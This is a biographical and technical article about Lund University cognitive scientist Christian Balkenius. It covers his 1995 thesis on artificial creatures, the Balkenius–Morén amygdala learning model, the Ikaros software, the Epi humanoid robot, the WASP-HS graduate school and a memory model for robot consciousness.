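# Christian Balkenius: career and work in cognitive science and robotics at Lund University

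## Career at Lund University since the 1995 doctoral thesis

Christian Balkenius is professor of cognitive science at Lund University in Sweden. Cognitive science is the study of how minds work, and it draws on psychology, neuroscience, linguistics, philosophy and computer science. Balkenius writes theories of mental or brain processes as programs, called computational models, and compares their behaviour with data from animals or people. Many of the programs also control robots. On his Lund University profile, he lists cognitive development as his main interest, particularly sensorimotor and emotional development.

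Balkenius has a background in mathematics, linguistics and computer science, with some philosophy and psychology, according to an interview in Lund University's magazine (*Robots*). The earliest paper in the university's list of his publications (*Christian Balkenius*) dates from 1991 and concerns the efficient programming of neural networks. He received his doctorate in 1995. His main supervisor was Peter Gärdenfors, a philosopher who was Lund's professor of cognitive science from 1988 to 2016 and who also lists him as a postdoctoral collaborator (*Curriculum Vitae*). According to Lund's record of the thesis, *Natural Intelligence in Artificial Creatures*, Anders Lansner was the opponent, the outside scholar who examines a Swedish thesis in public.

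After his doctorate, Balkenius wrote on computer vision and on recognising patterns in nerve signals in 1996, and compared existing models of classical conditioning in 1998. In 2001 the Lund group began Ikaros, a software framework for building brain models and running them on robots. In 2012 he edited the proceedings of a conference on the simulation of adaptive behaviour with Tom Ziemke and John Hallam, according to the bibliography dblp. Lund University's staff page *Christian Balkenius* (2017), dated February of that year, lists him as professor in the Department of Philosophy, where Lund's cognitive scientists work.

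### The 1995 thesis

In his thesis, *Natural Intelligence in Artificial Creatures* (1995), Balkenius asked which mechanisms an animal or a robot needs for cognition, and how those mechanisms interact. To answer this, he set out to build a complete artificial nervous system for a simulated creature. He therefore judged the system first by whether its parts worked together in a running program, and second by whether it agreed with experimental data. He thought an entirely realistic model of a nervous system was impossible with the knowledge of the time, so he claimed a likeness to real brains only at the level of functions.

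He drew mainly on animal learning theory and behaviour-based robotics, and he built the creature's nervous system from neural networks.

Animal learning theory is largely the study of conditioning, which is learning that one event predicts another, or that an action brings a reward or punishment. In classical conditioning, one event comes to predict another: Ivan Pavlov's dogs heard a sound before each meal and came to salivate at the sound. In instrumental conditioning, the animal's own action matters. Edward Thorndike's cats learned to work a lever because it let them out of a box. The best-known mathematical account of classical conditioning is the rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972:

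ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here V is how strongly a cue predicts an outcome, and ΔV is the change in V after one trial. λ is the maximum V the outcome can support, ΣV is the sum of V for all the cues present, and α and β set the speed of learning. So the animal learns from its error, the gap between what happened and what it expected. Suppose a light already predicts food perfectly, which makes ΣV equal to λ. If a tone now sounds with the light before the food, the error is zero and the animal learns nothing about the tone. Psychologists call this blocking, and it is one of the effects Balkenius modelled. He also pointed out that the rule is mathematically identical to one the engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff devised for adaptive filters. Such parallels made him curious whether people who study animals and people who design machines could use each other's ideas.

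A neural network is a set of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and sends on an output that depends on the sum. Engineers use these networks because they can learn, which they do by changing the weights. In *Natural Intelligence for Autonomous Agents*, a 1994 paper that prepared the ground for the thesis, Balkenius warned against overstating the resemblance between these units and real neurons.

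Behaviour-based robotics began as a reaction against earlier AI robots, which held a model of the world and a goal, searched for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal, and then carried it out. In 1986 Rodney Brooks proposed building robots from many small control loops, each of which connects some sensors to some motors for one purpose, such as avoiding obstacles. In his subsumption architecture the loops form layers. A higher layer can monitor and override a lower one, but the lower one works without it. Brooks and others at first rejected all internal representations, including memory, arguing that a robot can always consult the world itself. Balkenius kept the layers and the emphasis on complete creatures, but he did not follow Brooks on memory. Rats in a radial maze, for example, where several arms run out from a centre, have to remember which arms they have already visited.

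### The case against one general law of learning

Balkenius thought that no single rule governs how associations between a stimulus and a response form. Behaviourist psychologists had assumed for decades that one did, and that all behaviour consists of such associations. He first criticised their method. The early researchers put rats in a copy of the Hampton Court garden maze, then in simpler and simpler mazes, and finally in the Skinner box, where a rat can either press a lever or not. By then they had removed everything else an animal might learn, so they could not discover that their assumption was false.

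Less restrictive experiments gave different results. In 1930 MacFarlane trained rats to swim through a maze to food, then drained the maze. The rats ran to the food with almost no errors, so they could not have learned a chain of swimming movements. In the same year Tolman and Honzik let one group of rats explore a maze for eleven days without reward. Once food appeared in the goal box, these rats almost immediately did as well as rats that had received food throughout, because they had already learned the maze without reward.

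The strongest evidence for Balkenius's case is a 1966 experiment by Garcia and Koelling. Some rats drank water while a device flashed a light and made a noise at each contact, and others drank water flavored with saccharine. Within each group, half of the rats later received electric shocks and half an injection that made them ill. The next day, the rats that had drunk the bright, noisy water avoided it if they had been shocked, but not if they had been ill. The result was the reverse for the sweet water. Rats are therefore predisposed to connect taste with illness, and lights and noises with pain. If one general rule linked any cue to any consequence, all four groups should have learned about equally well.

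Innate behaviour also interferes with learning. Rats learn almost immediately to avoid a shock by running away, because running is one of their natural defences, but they have great trouble learning to avoid it by pressing a bar. When Masterson changed the apparatus in 1970 so that pressing the bar let the rat out of the box, rats learned to press it easily. Balkenius concluded that the behaviourists' learning curves were slow and regular because they had chosen artificial tasks for which their animals were unprepared.

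He also saw the rival theories of animal learning reappear in AI. Thorndike's view, that rewards strengthen the actions that lead to them, corresponds to reinforcement learning. One such method, Q-learning, stores an expected reward for every combination of situation and action, and the machine picks the action with the highest value. Tolman's view, that animals acquire knowledge of the world, corresponds to planning programs, which store what each action leads to. The difference matters in another of Tolman and Honzik's mazes, where rats that knew three routes to food found the shortest one blocked at a point that the second-shortest also passed through. An animal that only ranked its routes by past reward would try the second-shortest next, but the rats went straight to the third, which seems to require some internal model of the maze. Balkenius proposed that animals have both sorts of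 learning and use whichever the task demands.

Balkenius states his conclusion in a strong form and a weak form. At the start of the argument he writes that general laws of learning do not exist, and that any AI built on one or a few simple principles "is thus bound to fail". By the end of the chapter he finds it unlikely that one mechanism explains all the cases, and says that if one does, it must be very different from any theory available at the time. The experiments support the weak form. They refute stimulus–response learning as a complete account and show that evolution supplied animals with specialised biases, but it doesn't follow that engineers have to build such biases into their systems. Large language models acquire a very wide range of abilities from training that consists mostly of predicting text, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form. However, Balkenius was trying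 to solve the problem for creatures with bodies and competing needs, and language models are not such creatures.

### The artificial creature

The smallest part of the proposed nervous system is the behaviour module, a fixed way of turning sensor readings into movement. Several of these combine into an engagement module, which handles one of the creature's tasks, such as feeding. Balkenius sorted behaviour into four classes: appetitive (toward something good), aversive (away from something bad), exploratory (toward something new) and neutral. The neutral class separates walking around a table from fleeing a predator, which a single scale from pleasant to unpleasant cannot do.

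The creature also has several kinds of learning built on top of the modules, all triggered by a mismatch between what it expected and what it sensed. If a reward fails to arrive, for instance, the creature forms a new category, since its old description of the situation was evidently too coarse. A central motivational system weighs internal needs against external opportunities and selects one engagement at a time. Emotions are states that rewards and punishments produce. In Balkenius's formula, motivation tells the creature what it should do, and emotion tells it what it should have done. There is no planning module. Planning was supposed to emerge when the creature's expectations ran on internally, without sensory input, but the thesis only sketches this as a possible extension.

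The 1994 paper has a worked example of the simplest layer. The simulated agent moves on a flat surface with walls, other agents, and objects that give off smells. It has pairs of smell sensors along its front, two whiskers that react to contact, and a motor-driven wheel on each side. Each smell sensor speeds up the motor on the opposite side of the body. If food lies to the left, the left sensor picks up the stronger smell, the right wheel turns faster, and the agent turns left toward the food. Changing the connection weights makes the agent turn away instead, or slow down as it gets close. The design, which comes from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, produces what looks like pursuit without any map, goal or plan.

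Balkenius then generalised the example. If the food has a potential of +1 and a harmful object has a potential of −1, the agent follows the slopes between them, like a ball on uneven ground. He took what he called "the extreme view" that every problem of behaviour comes down to constructing the right slopes. A reactive layer gets them directly from the senses, a second layer learns them from rewards, and a third computes them in advance from a model of the world. Each layer adds abilities, but the agent can function without the upper ones, so an error in the model does not disable it.

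Balkenius also disagreed with Brooks's view that a robot needs no central control. He argued that one part of an agent cannot search for food while another part dances, and that the risk of such conflicts grows quickly as the control system gets larger. Something therefore has to switch whole engagements on and off, although this "central" control need not sit in any one place and may arise from the interaction of the modules.

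All of this ran in simulation. The agent did not yet use vision, and in an earlier version Balkenius had faked the perceptual input. He accepted Brooks's warning that a simulated world makes it easy to overlook the difficulties of the real one, and wrote that nobody could be sure of the architecture until a physical robot had used it. The thesis has the same limit. A running program is good evidence that a set of mechanisms can work together, but on its own it is rather weak evidence that brains contain them.

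### The research group

A group that goes by several names took on the move to physical robots. Lund University's research portal lists it as Cognitive modeling, a group of senior researchers, doctoral students and master's students who model parts of the brain and how these communicate during learning or the retrieval of memories. It is also called the LUCS Robotics Group, after Lund University Cognitive Science (LUCS), the unit it belongs to. Its goal is a large-scale brain model that can control every function of a robot, according to Lund University's *LUCS Robotics Group* (2025). The main platform in its laboratory, the Cognitive Robotics Lab, is the humanoid robot Epi. An older robot, built for the European project Goal-Leaders, had the task of stacking building blocks.

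Lund University's recruitment text *Assistant Professor in Cognitive Science specialising in cognitive modeling* credits the group with a leading part in defining epigenetic robotics, the study of cognitive development using robots. A department looking for applicants has reason to present itself favourably, but the field did go on to have its own international conference series.

Gärdenfors supervised the thesis and published the first outline of the agent architecture with Balkenius in 1993. He later contributed to the group's memory model for a conscious robot, which Trond Arild Tjøstheim co-authored. Jan Morén developed the model of emotional learning in the amygdala with Balkenius. Balkenius, Morén, Birger Johansson and Magnus Johnsson wrote *Ikaros* (2010), the main early description of the group's software. Johansson has worked on the software and the robots, and manages the group's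 research infrastructure with Balkenius.

In May 2025, Lund University's *People* (2025) listed Tjøstheim as a researcher at the laboratory and Birger Johansson as an affiliated researcher. The philosopher Ingar Brinck and the senior lecturer Valentina Fantasia were also members. Gärdenfors does not name Morén, Birger Johansson or Tjøstheim among his own doctoral students, though he does name Petter Johansson, a different researcher. Balkenius has supervised A. Krantz's dissertation since 2020, with Birger Johansson as assistant supervisor.

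### Hawkmoths, artificial hands and moral choices

Balkenius has also applied his methods outside robotics. The bibliography *Christian Balkenius* includes a 2005 model of attention in autism and a 2006 paper on learning in hawkmoths. Also in 2006, he and his co-authors used a neural network and a data glove to let electrical signals from muscles control a computer-animated hand, a step toward better prostheses. Lund University lists a 2013 study that transferred the sense of touch from an artificial hand to the skin of the forearm, in amputees and able-bodied volunteers. He returned to Q-learning in a 2015 conference paper about picking flowers in the computer game Minecraft.

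*Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, a paper from the same year by Balkenius, Philip Pärnamets and colleagues, relates more directly to his later interest in ethics. In the experiment, participants considered moral questions with two possible answers on a screen while a camera tracked their eyes. For each question, the computer randomly picked one answer as the target. As soon as a participant had looked at the target for a set time, the computer interrupted and asked for a decision. Participants did not know about this, yet their choices leaned toward the target.

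The experimenters controlled only when participants were asked to answer, without adding arguments or hiding information. Because the target was chosen at random, participants' prior opinions cannot explain the lean towards it. The result still has more than one possible explanation. Looking at an answer may make it more attractive. Or preference may fluctuate during deliberation and the eyes may follow it, so that the computer asked people to answer when they happened to favour the target. A related conference paper listed by Lund University models moral choice as a diffusion process that depends on where a person looks. In such a model, support for the two answers builds up noisily until one reaches a threshold, and the answer the person is looking at gains support faster. If this model is right, an interruption matters because it stops the process when it could still have gone the other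 way.

### The WASP-HS graduate school

Since 2019 Balkenius has also had a national role in WASP-HS, a Swedish research programme on how AI and autonomous systems affect people and society. The Wallenberg foundations fund it and its larger technical counterpart, WASP. They promised WASP-HS up to SEK 660 million for 2019 to 2028, of which the first 16 research projects shared SEK 96 million, according to Linköping University's *WASP Humanities and Society at IEI and TEMA*. The plans also included at least ten new research groups, twelve visiting professors and a graduate school with up to 70 doctoral students.

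Umeå University coordinates the programme, but Balkenius became director of the graduate school and ran it from Lund, at first with Brinck as his only colleague. The first students were to start in autumn 2020. According to Umeå University's *WASP-HS Graduate School*, the school admits students in cohorts and puts people from different disciplines into teams that work on practical problems. In the interview with Lund University, Balkenius said he was pleased that foundations that had paid for so much of Sweden's AI research now wanted to fund work on its consequences.

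The programme has since grown. Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation's *WASP–HS* puts the grant at SEK 765 million for 2019 to 2031 and the number of doctoral students at about 100, and names the sociologist Christofer Edling as director of the whole programme. Lund University's *Christian Balkenius*, an undated page of the university's AI network, lists Balkenius as director of the graduate school. Lund University's *Management Team WASP-HS, appointed member 2019-2024* records his membership of the management team, and the research portal lists him as coordinator of a project that runs until the end of 2028, the programme's original closing date. He probably remains involved, but none of these entries confirms that he still directs the graduate school in December 2026.

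## The amygdala model, the Ikaros software and the Epi robot

After the 1995 thesis, Balkenius and Jan Morén built a model of the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that helps animals learn what to fear and what to seek. *Emotional Learning* (Balkenius and Morén, 2001), published in *Cybernetics and Systems*, presents the model. Lund University's catalogue lists this article under Morén and Balkenius (2000), perhaps through confusion with *A computational model of emotional learning in the amygdala* (2000), a conference paper with Morén as first author. *Emotion and Learning* (Morén, 2002), a doctoral thesis that Balkenius supervised, describes the model in full.

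The model is an early example of what the Lund group calls a system-level brain model. Morén made its parts stand for whole brain regions rather than individual nerve cells, and its output is behaviour that researchers can measure. The parts are very simple, and most of what the model can do comes from how they are connected.

### How the model learns and inhibits

One part of the model stands for the amygdala. It learns that a cue predicts a reward or punishment, and it never unlearns this. The other part stands for the orbitofrontal cortex, an area of the frontal lobe just above the eyes, and it learns to inhibit the response when the prediction no longer holds. Morén made the amygdala's learning permanent for two reasons. First, several studies had found that such learning is very hard to reverse, and phobias tend to come back even after treatment. Second, retesting is dangerous, because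 an animal that checks whether a predator is still a threat may be killed.

Each cue, such as a light or a tone, has a strength S. The amygdala part multiplies S by a weight V to give a response A, and the orbitofrontal part multiplies S by a weight W to give an inhibition O. The model's output is the emotional response E:

E = [ΣA − ΣO]⁺

Here Σ is the sum over all the cues present, and the brackets with the plus sign turn any negative result into zero. After each trial the weights change as follows:

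ΔV = αS[R − ΣA]⁺

ΔW = βSRₒ

R is the strength of the reward or punishment, α and β are learning rates, and Rₒ is an error signal inside the orbitofrontal part:

Rₒ = [ΣA − R]⁺ − ΣO, if the reward arrives

Rₒ = [ΣA − ΣO]⁺, if it does not

The rule for V is close to the Rescorla–Wagner rule, but V can only rise. When the reward arrives, the rule for W moves the inhibition toward the amount by which the amygdala's response exceeds the reward, which is usually zero. When the reward doesn't arrive, the inhibition grows until it cancels the response.

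For example, one cue can be paired with one reward, both of strength 1, using Morén's values of 0.2 for α, 0.4 for β and 0.1 for the starting weight V. W starts at zero. On the first trial, V grows by 0.2 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.18, to 0.28. After ten trials it has reached 0.90. If the reward then stops, V stays at 0.90, but W grows by 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36, so the output drops to 0.54. The output falls by another 40% on each further trial.

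| Stage | V | W | Output E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| After 1 rewarded trial | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| After 5 rewarded trials | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| After 10 rewarded trials | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Then 1 trial without reward | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Then 5 trials without reward | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Then 1 rewarded trial | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Then 3 rewarded trials | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.77 |

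The last rows show faster relearning. The output took five trials to pass 0.7 the first time but only three the second, because the separate inhibition had suppressed the association without erasing it. Animals also relearn faster than they first learn. The plain Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot explain this, since in that rule extinction erases the association and the animal has to start again from nothing.

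### Results and limits

In Morén's simulations, the two-part model reproduced acquisition, extinction, faster relearning and blocking. It also reproduced conditioned inhibition, in which a cue that has signalled the absence of a reward suppresses the response to a different cue. The model learned to respond to one of two similar stimuli and then to switch when the reward moved to the other. The simulations matched the direction of the effects in animal experiments, but Morén did not try to fit the numbers.

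The model failed at positive patterning, where an animal has to respond to two cues together but to neither alone. Morén gives the example of a driver who need not react to a child playing in the street or to a moving car, but must react strongly to both at once. The simulation at first appeared to succeed, but Morén traced the effect to repeated extinction between trials. The model's equations make positive patterning impossible. If the output is zero for each cue alone, the inhibition for each cue is at least as large as the response. The summed inhibition is then at least as large as the summed response, so the output for the pair is also zero.

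To solve this, Morén added a third part, for the hippocampus. It forms a node for each combination of a stimulus and a place, and builds a representation of the context from the nodes that are active together. When an expected stimulus is missing from its place, the model switches to another context or creates a new one. The orbitofrontal part then learns a separate weight for each pairing of stimulus and context, while the amygdala's learning applies in every context. The extended model learned positive patterning fairly well, although it never quite stopped responding to the single cues. It also learned the reverse task, responding to either cue alone but not to both together. A response extinguished in one place returned when the cue appeared in another, as it does in animals.

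Morén also switched off parts of the model as a rough analogue of brain damage. Without the orbitofrontal part, the model could still learn associations but not extinguish them. People with frontal damage have similar trouble when the rules of a card-sorting test change. In a rat experiment that Morén cites, animals with orbitofrontal damage kept responding eagerly to a light that had signalled food, even after the food had become unpleasant. The comparison with this experiment is only indirect, because the model has a single output and cannot represent something that turns from good to bad. Morén warned that one such parallel came about for the "wrong" reasons.

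Morén concedes in the abstract of the thesis that the model cannot handle time-dependent effects, which is its most serious limit. Every stimulus lasts exactly one step and must come exactly one step before the reward. This rules out trace conditioning, where a gap separates the end of the cue from the reward, and secondary conditioning, where one cue comes to predict another. Morén compared the model with five others, including an earlier one by Balkenius. All five could handle trace conditioning, but unlike Morén's model, none could reproduce the return of an extinguished response in a new context. Morén thought the model could keep this ability if the others' timing mechanisms were added, but did not try this in the thesis.

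In *A neurocomputational amygdala model of auditory fear conditioning*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2012) called the Balkenius–Morén model more comprehensive than an earlier one by Jorge Armony and colleagues. But they objected that some of its modules consist only of linear units, whose output is proportional to their input. They wanted to replace these to make the model more biologically plausible and more flexible. The model's failure at patterning supports the point about flexibility, at least for the two-part version, which responds to a pair of cues by adding its responses to each. They also criticised a group of models, including this one, for using abstract numbers as input instead of the sights and sounds an animal receives. Their own model took in synthetic tones and could learn the timing between a tone and what followed it.

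The criticism of abstract input applies to every simulation in Morén's thesis. Morén hoped to run the model on a robot, where stimuli and places would come from real sensors. The model would first have to handle hundreds of stimuli and produce more than one number. It would also need a separate system for choosing actions, because it only evaluates its input.

### Ikaros

The Lund group built Ikaros to connect the brain models that run together on a robot and keep them on schedule. Balkenius, Morén and Johansson describe how it works in *System-Level Cognitive Modeling with Ikaros* (2006). The basic unit is the module, a piece of code with inputs and outputs. A module may stand for a brain region, read images from a camera, send commands to a motor or do simple arithmetic. The user writes a text file that lists the modules and the connections between them, such as one from the output of a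 thalamus module to the input of an amygdala module.

All the modules exchange data in one format, matrices of decimal numbers. A camera image is a matrix of brightness values, and the response of an amygdala model is a matrix with a single entry. Ikaros doesn't interpret the numbers, and programmers can write the inside of a module however they like. The shared format makes it more likely that two models written by different people will work together. It also lets a researcher replace one model with another, for example of the cerebellum, and see how the robot's overall behaviour changes.

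Ikaros runs in discrete steps called ticks. On each tick, every module reads its inputs and calculates its outputs, and then Ikaros copies the outputs to wherever they are needed. A signal therefore normally takes one tick to cross each connection. At 40 ticks a second, a signal that crosses ten connections arrives a quarter of a second late. Ikaros also offers connections with no delay, provided that they do not form a loop, because each module in the loop would have to wait for another's result before it could run.

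A robot's software has to keep pace with the physical world, whereas an ordinary simulation can take any amount of time over each step. In real-time mode, Ikaros starts each tick at a set time and reports when the calculations take too long. In 2006 it could keep time to within a millisecond on a Mac, although other programs on the same computer could still interfere. Modules can also run at different speeds, so that heavy image processing doesn't slow down the control of the arms. Balkenius and colleagues give the example of a vision module that runs five times a second alongside a motor module that runs a hundred times a second.

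Running in real time also affects the models, as Johansson, Tjøstheim and Balkenius (2025) point out in *System-level brain modeling*. A learning rate is an amount of change per step, so a robot that takes twice as many steps per second will learn about twice as fast unless someone rescales the rate. This problem did not arise in the Balkenius–Morén model because its steps did not correspond to any length of time.

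In 2006 the group's further plans for Ikaros included expanding a database of conditioning experiments that a simulator could run. The group had collected about 200 experiments since 1996 and wanted to reach about 1,000 and cover other kinds of learning. The existing database worked only with Lund's own simulator, so the group had been unable to share it with researchers who asked. By 2020, according to Balkenius and colleagues, more than 100 people had contributed code to Ikaros and more than 100 publications had reported work that used it.

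### Epi

The group designed Epi for experiments on development. *Epi* (Johansson, Tjøstheim and Balkenius, 2020) describes a robot with childlike proportions that still looks plainly like a machine. Its neck has two degrees of freedom. Each eye contains a camera and can turn sideways independently, and the two cameras together let the robot judge depth. An arm can move in five independent ways, three of them at the shoulder and the other two at the elbow and wrist.

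The hand has four movable fingers and a fixed thumb. A single motor drives all four fingers through a mechanism that spreads the force between them, so the hand closes around an object whatever its shape. The control system therefore does not have to calculate a position for every finger. The rigid parts of the hand are 3D-printed, and the joints and tendons are polyurethane rubber. The robot's irises can change colour, its pupils can widen and narrow, and a grid of small lights serves as its mouth.

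Ikaros controls the robot and runs most sensing and movement at 40 steps a second. In December 2021 the laboratory had five versions, one on a mobile base, according to LUCS Robotics Group's *Epi*. There is also a smaller version with only a head and torso. The software and the files for printing the parts are free to download, so other laboratories can build their own.

In *A System-Level Brain Model for Enactive Haptic Perception in a Humanoid Robot*, Ingvarsdóttir, Johansson and colleagues (2023) used such a robot to study haptic perception, which is perception through active touch, as when someone finds a key in a pocket. They argue that perception comes from active interaction between an organism and its surroundings, and that touch is an especially clear case because it depends entirely on exploring the object. Their model represents the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch,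 and the motor cortex, which directs movement. It uses signals from the robot to categorize the objects the robot touches. Unlike in Morén's model, movement is part of how the system identifies what is in its hand.

### What makes a good brain model

The 2025 method paper sets out the system-level approach behind all this work. Johansson, Tjøstheim and Balkenius place it between detailed models of nerve cells and abstract models of the mind, whose parts have names such as "memory" or "attention". In a system-level model, attention may result from many brain regions working together, with no single region responsible for it. The three are wary of models built from familiar parts because researchers tend to find what they expect, a concern similar to Balkenius's earlier criticism of the behaviourists.

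A modeller has to decide what the components are, what each one does and how they are connected, as well as what information passes between them, how it is coded and how the model handles time. All of these are clear in the amygdala model except how it handles time.

*System-level brain modeling* distinguishes three ways to check a model. Structural validation compares the model's connections with those that anatomists have found in real brains. Functional validation compares the activity of the model's parts with recorded brain activity, which is difficult because researchers disagree about the boundaries of functional regions and it is often unclear what counts as a region's output. Behavioural validation, the main benchmark, compares what the model does with what animals or people do in experiments. On a robot, this comparison usually has to be qualitative because exact reaction times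 depend on the motors, but the way reaction time changes with practice can still be informative.

The strictest demand is that a model should reproduce all the correct data with the same parameters, which are adjustable numbers such as learning rates. A model with enough parameters can fit almost anything. The three give the Rescorla–Wagner rule as an example of a model that fails this demand. It explains a range of conditioning results, but researchers have to change its parameters for each experiment, which makes it less convincing as a general explanation. Morén used the same learning rates across the main simulations, which is in the spirit of this demand, but it is easier to do this when a model only has to get the direction of an effect right.

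The group's best example of its own standard is a model of pupil size, first published by Johansson and Balkenius in 2018. Most of its brain regions follow one equation:

ε dx/dt = α + β/(1 + S) × ΣEwu − γΣI − x

Here x is the activity of a region and α is its resting level. E stands for the excitatory inputs, each multiplied by a weight w and a slowly adapting gain u, and I stands for the inhibitory inputs. S is a second kind of inhibition that scales the excitation down instead of subtracting from it. β and γ set the strength of excitation and inhibition, and ε sets how fast the activity changes. The activity settles where excitation and inhibition balance. The region's output levels off as x grows, so these units are nonlinear, unlike those in the amygdala model. The weights are fixed at 1 except in the amygdala and the cerebellum, where the model learns.

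In simulation, this model reproduced five findings. The pupil narrows in light and widens at new images and at emotional ones, pleasant or unpleasant. It narrows at a picture of the sun even when the picture is no brighter than others. A signal conditioned to trigger fear weakens the pupil's response to light. The model also gave the right relation between how long the pupil takes to widen and to narrow, although it has almost no free parameters. This is better evidence than a fitted curve because the modellers did not set the relation by hand.

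The group then used the model to control Epi's pupils. They replaced the visual part with one that could recognise objects through the cameras, and the fixed delay in the cerebellum with a more flexible one, because timing varied more in the real world. They had originally adjusted that delay to match conditioning data, so even this model involved some fitting. Later versions added brain regions to explain why people's pupils widen when they see wide pupils in others, and to model trust. According to the method paper, extra assumptions made for a single phenomenon suggest overfitting, so the case for these additions depends on how well independent anatomical evidence supports them. The three also acknowledge that the model covers only a very small part of behaviour.

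A model should ideally make new predictions that experimenters then test. Johansson, Tjøstheim and Balkenius admit that this seldom happens, for two reasons. Modellers and experimenters are often different people, and they may not even talk to each other, partly because they want different things from research. Experiments also take months or years, while a modeller can change a program in an instant and cannot realistically wait that long before making improvements.

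Their alternative is to explain as much existing data as possible with as few assumptions as possible, and to justify those assumptions by something other than that data. This is sensible but weaker, because a modeller who already knows the results can keep adjusting the design until the model reproduces them, even without changing any parameters. Statisticians have formulas that penalise a model for complexity, but the three write that brain modellers usually have only their own judgement. They do suggest one way a model can guide experiments. If it reproduces many results but fails to reproduce one, that experiment is worth repeating, since some published findings are wrong.

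They want future models to be compared on shared benchmarks, as engineers do with artificial neural networks. A good model would have about as many systems as the brain, solve its problems in a biologically plausible way and perform a wide range of standard psychological tests. It would also match the published results quantitatively, including the timing of responses and measures of brain activity. They estimate that this requires time steps of about one millisecond, whereas most of Epi's processing runs in 25-millisecond steps.

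The group is working on a model called BAM that is meant to meet these standards. It runs on Ikaros and already controls Epi. When complete, it should include several hundred brain regions and undergo tests of conditioning, attention, memory, eye–hand coordination and navigation, as well as the basic checks a neurologist would give a patient. In July 2025 the group had many of the parts, some from work going back 20 years, but had not yet combined them.

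## The 2018 memory model for a conscious robot

In his 1995 thesis, Balkenius expected planning to emerge once a creature's expectations could continue without sensory input, but he only sketched how. In *From Focused Thought to Reveries*, Balkenius, Tjøstheim and colleagues (2018) developed the sketch into a memory system and tested it in simulation. They also think a robot with this memory system, better senses and a way of choosing actions would have what it needs for a basic form of consciousness.

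At Lund, Hesslow and Jirenhed (2007) had already argued in *The inner world of a simple robot* that an extremely simple robot could have an inner world in the same sense as humans, because it could simulate perception. Balkenius (2017) outlined an early version of the memory model in *The inner and external world are two dynamical systems coupled by attention*. That version still included systems for emotion.

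### The inner world and two tests from infant research

The 2018 paper divides the contents of consciousness by how much the brain adds to its input. Sensations are immediate impressions, such as a taste, an itch or a colour. Perceptions are interpreted sensations. For example, people see the contours of an object, although nothing in the light that reaches the eye corresponds to a contour. Imaginations don't depend on current input, because the brain starts adding content by itself. To imagine something, an organism has to block its current sensations, which would otherwise conflict with the image. Balkenius and colleagues suspect that emotional tone is more fundamental than any of these, but they leave emotion aside.

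Perceptions and imaginations together make up the inner world. The psychologist Kenneth Craik argued that such a small-scale model of reality lets an organism try out actions before risking them in the real world.

The paper uses two memory tests as minimal criteria for deciding whether a system has an inner world. The first is object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when nobody can see them. A cat has object permanence if it expects a mouse that ran behind a curtain to come out on the other side. Jean Piaget tested infants by hiding a favourite object, for example under a pillow, and concluded that the ability develops between four and eight months of age. Some later researchers concluded that it develops earlier.

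The other is the A-not-B test. An experimenter hides a toy under box A, lets the infant find it, and repeats this several times, then hides the toy under box B while the infant watches. Infants of seven to ten months typically still look under A, but by twelve months they normally look under B.

### How the memory system works

The system has three connected networks. The identification network represents what an object is, as a pattern of properties, and corresponds roughly to the ventral ("what") pathway of the cortex. The localization network represents where the object is and corresponds to the parietal cortex and the hippocampus. Only one place can be active at a time, and each object has its own place, which stops the properties of different objects from being mixed up. The third network is a working memory modelled on the prefrontal cortex.

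The first two networks store memories as attractors, stable patterns of activity into which a network settles. John Hopfield described the classic version in 1982. In its simplest form, each node is either +1 or −1, and the weight between two nodes is the product of their values in the stored pattern. For example, a four-node network that stores the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1) might start from (+1, +1, −1, +1), with the last node wrong. The other three nodes send that node a total input of −3, so it switches to −1, which completes the pattern. Hopfield also defined an energy for every state, which here falls from 0 to −6. Stored memories are the low points of the energy, and the network's energy falls until it reaches the nearest one.

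A network that only did this would stay in its first memory forever. Balkenius and colleagues therefore added synaptic depression, which weakens connections as they are used. As the connections that hold the current pattern weaken, the network moves to another pattern, usually one that shares properties with the first. They also added delayed associations, which link the present state to the state that followed it in the past, so the network can replay a sequence in order.

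Balkenius, Tjøstheim and colleagues (2020), in *The Missing Link Between Memory and Reinforcement Learning*, later put these mechanisms into one equation:

dxᵢ/dt = Iᵢ(t) + Σⱼ (1 − dⱼᵢ) wⱼᵢ f(xⱼ(t − τⱼᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the activity of node i, Iᵢ is its outside input, and wⱼᵢ is the weight of the connection from node j. The function f turns activity into output, dⱼᵢ is the synaptic depression, and τⱼᵢ is the delay. (The published equation puts the weights outside the sum, but they differ between connections, so they must belong inside it.) With a short delay and little depression, the network settles into an attractor. As the depression grows, the attractor collapses. With a long delay, recent activity pushes the network toward what came next.

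Working memory consists of nodes that link objects to places represented in other networks, and it stores no pictures or properties itself. When the system perceives something, it recruits a new node for that combination of object and place, and the activity of the older nodes decays slightly. Given a later cue, the system selects a node based on how well it matches the cue and how active it still is. The selected node excites its object and place in the other networks and inhibits the alternatives, so a partial cue brings back the most recent similar memory.

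A comparator checks the input against the current attractor. Any difference adds to a signal called surprise, and a large enough mismatch resets the memory so that it can store the new stimulus. A gain setting controls how strongly random noise affects the system. At low gain the system stays in its current state or follows a learned sequence exactly, and at high gain it jumps between unrelated memories. In the brain, the locus coeruleus, a small arousal centre in the brainstem, probably controls this gain.

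### One A-not-B trial

In the A-not-B simulation, the modellers showed the system object X at place A several times, each time strengthening the long-term association between X and A. They then moved X to B, which created a second, weaker association and a new working memory node for X at B. To query the location of X, they activated the pattern for X alone.

The identification network settled into the attractor for X, which sent input to both places, A and B, through the long-term associations. Since only one place can be active, A and B competed. When the output of working memory was reduced to imitate a younger brain, the system answered A, which had the stronger association. With working memory at full strength, the newest node containing X supported B and inhibited A, so the system answered B.

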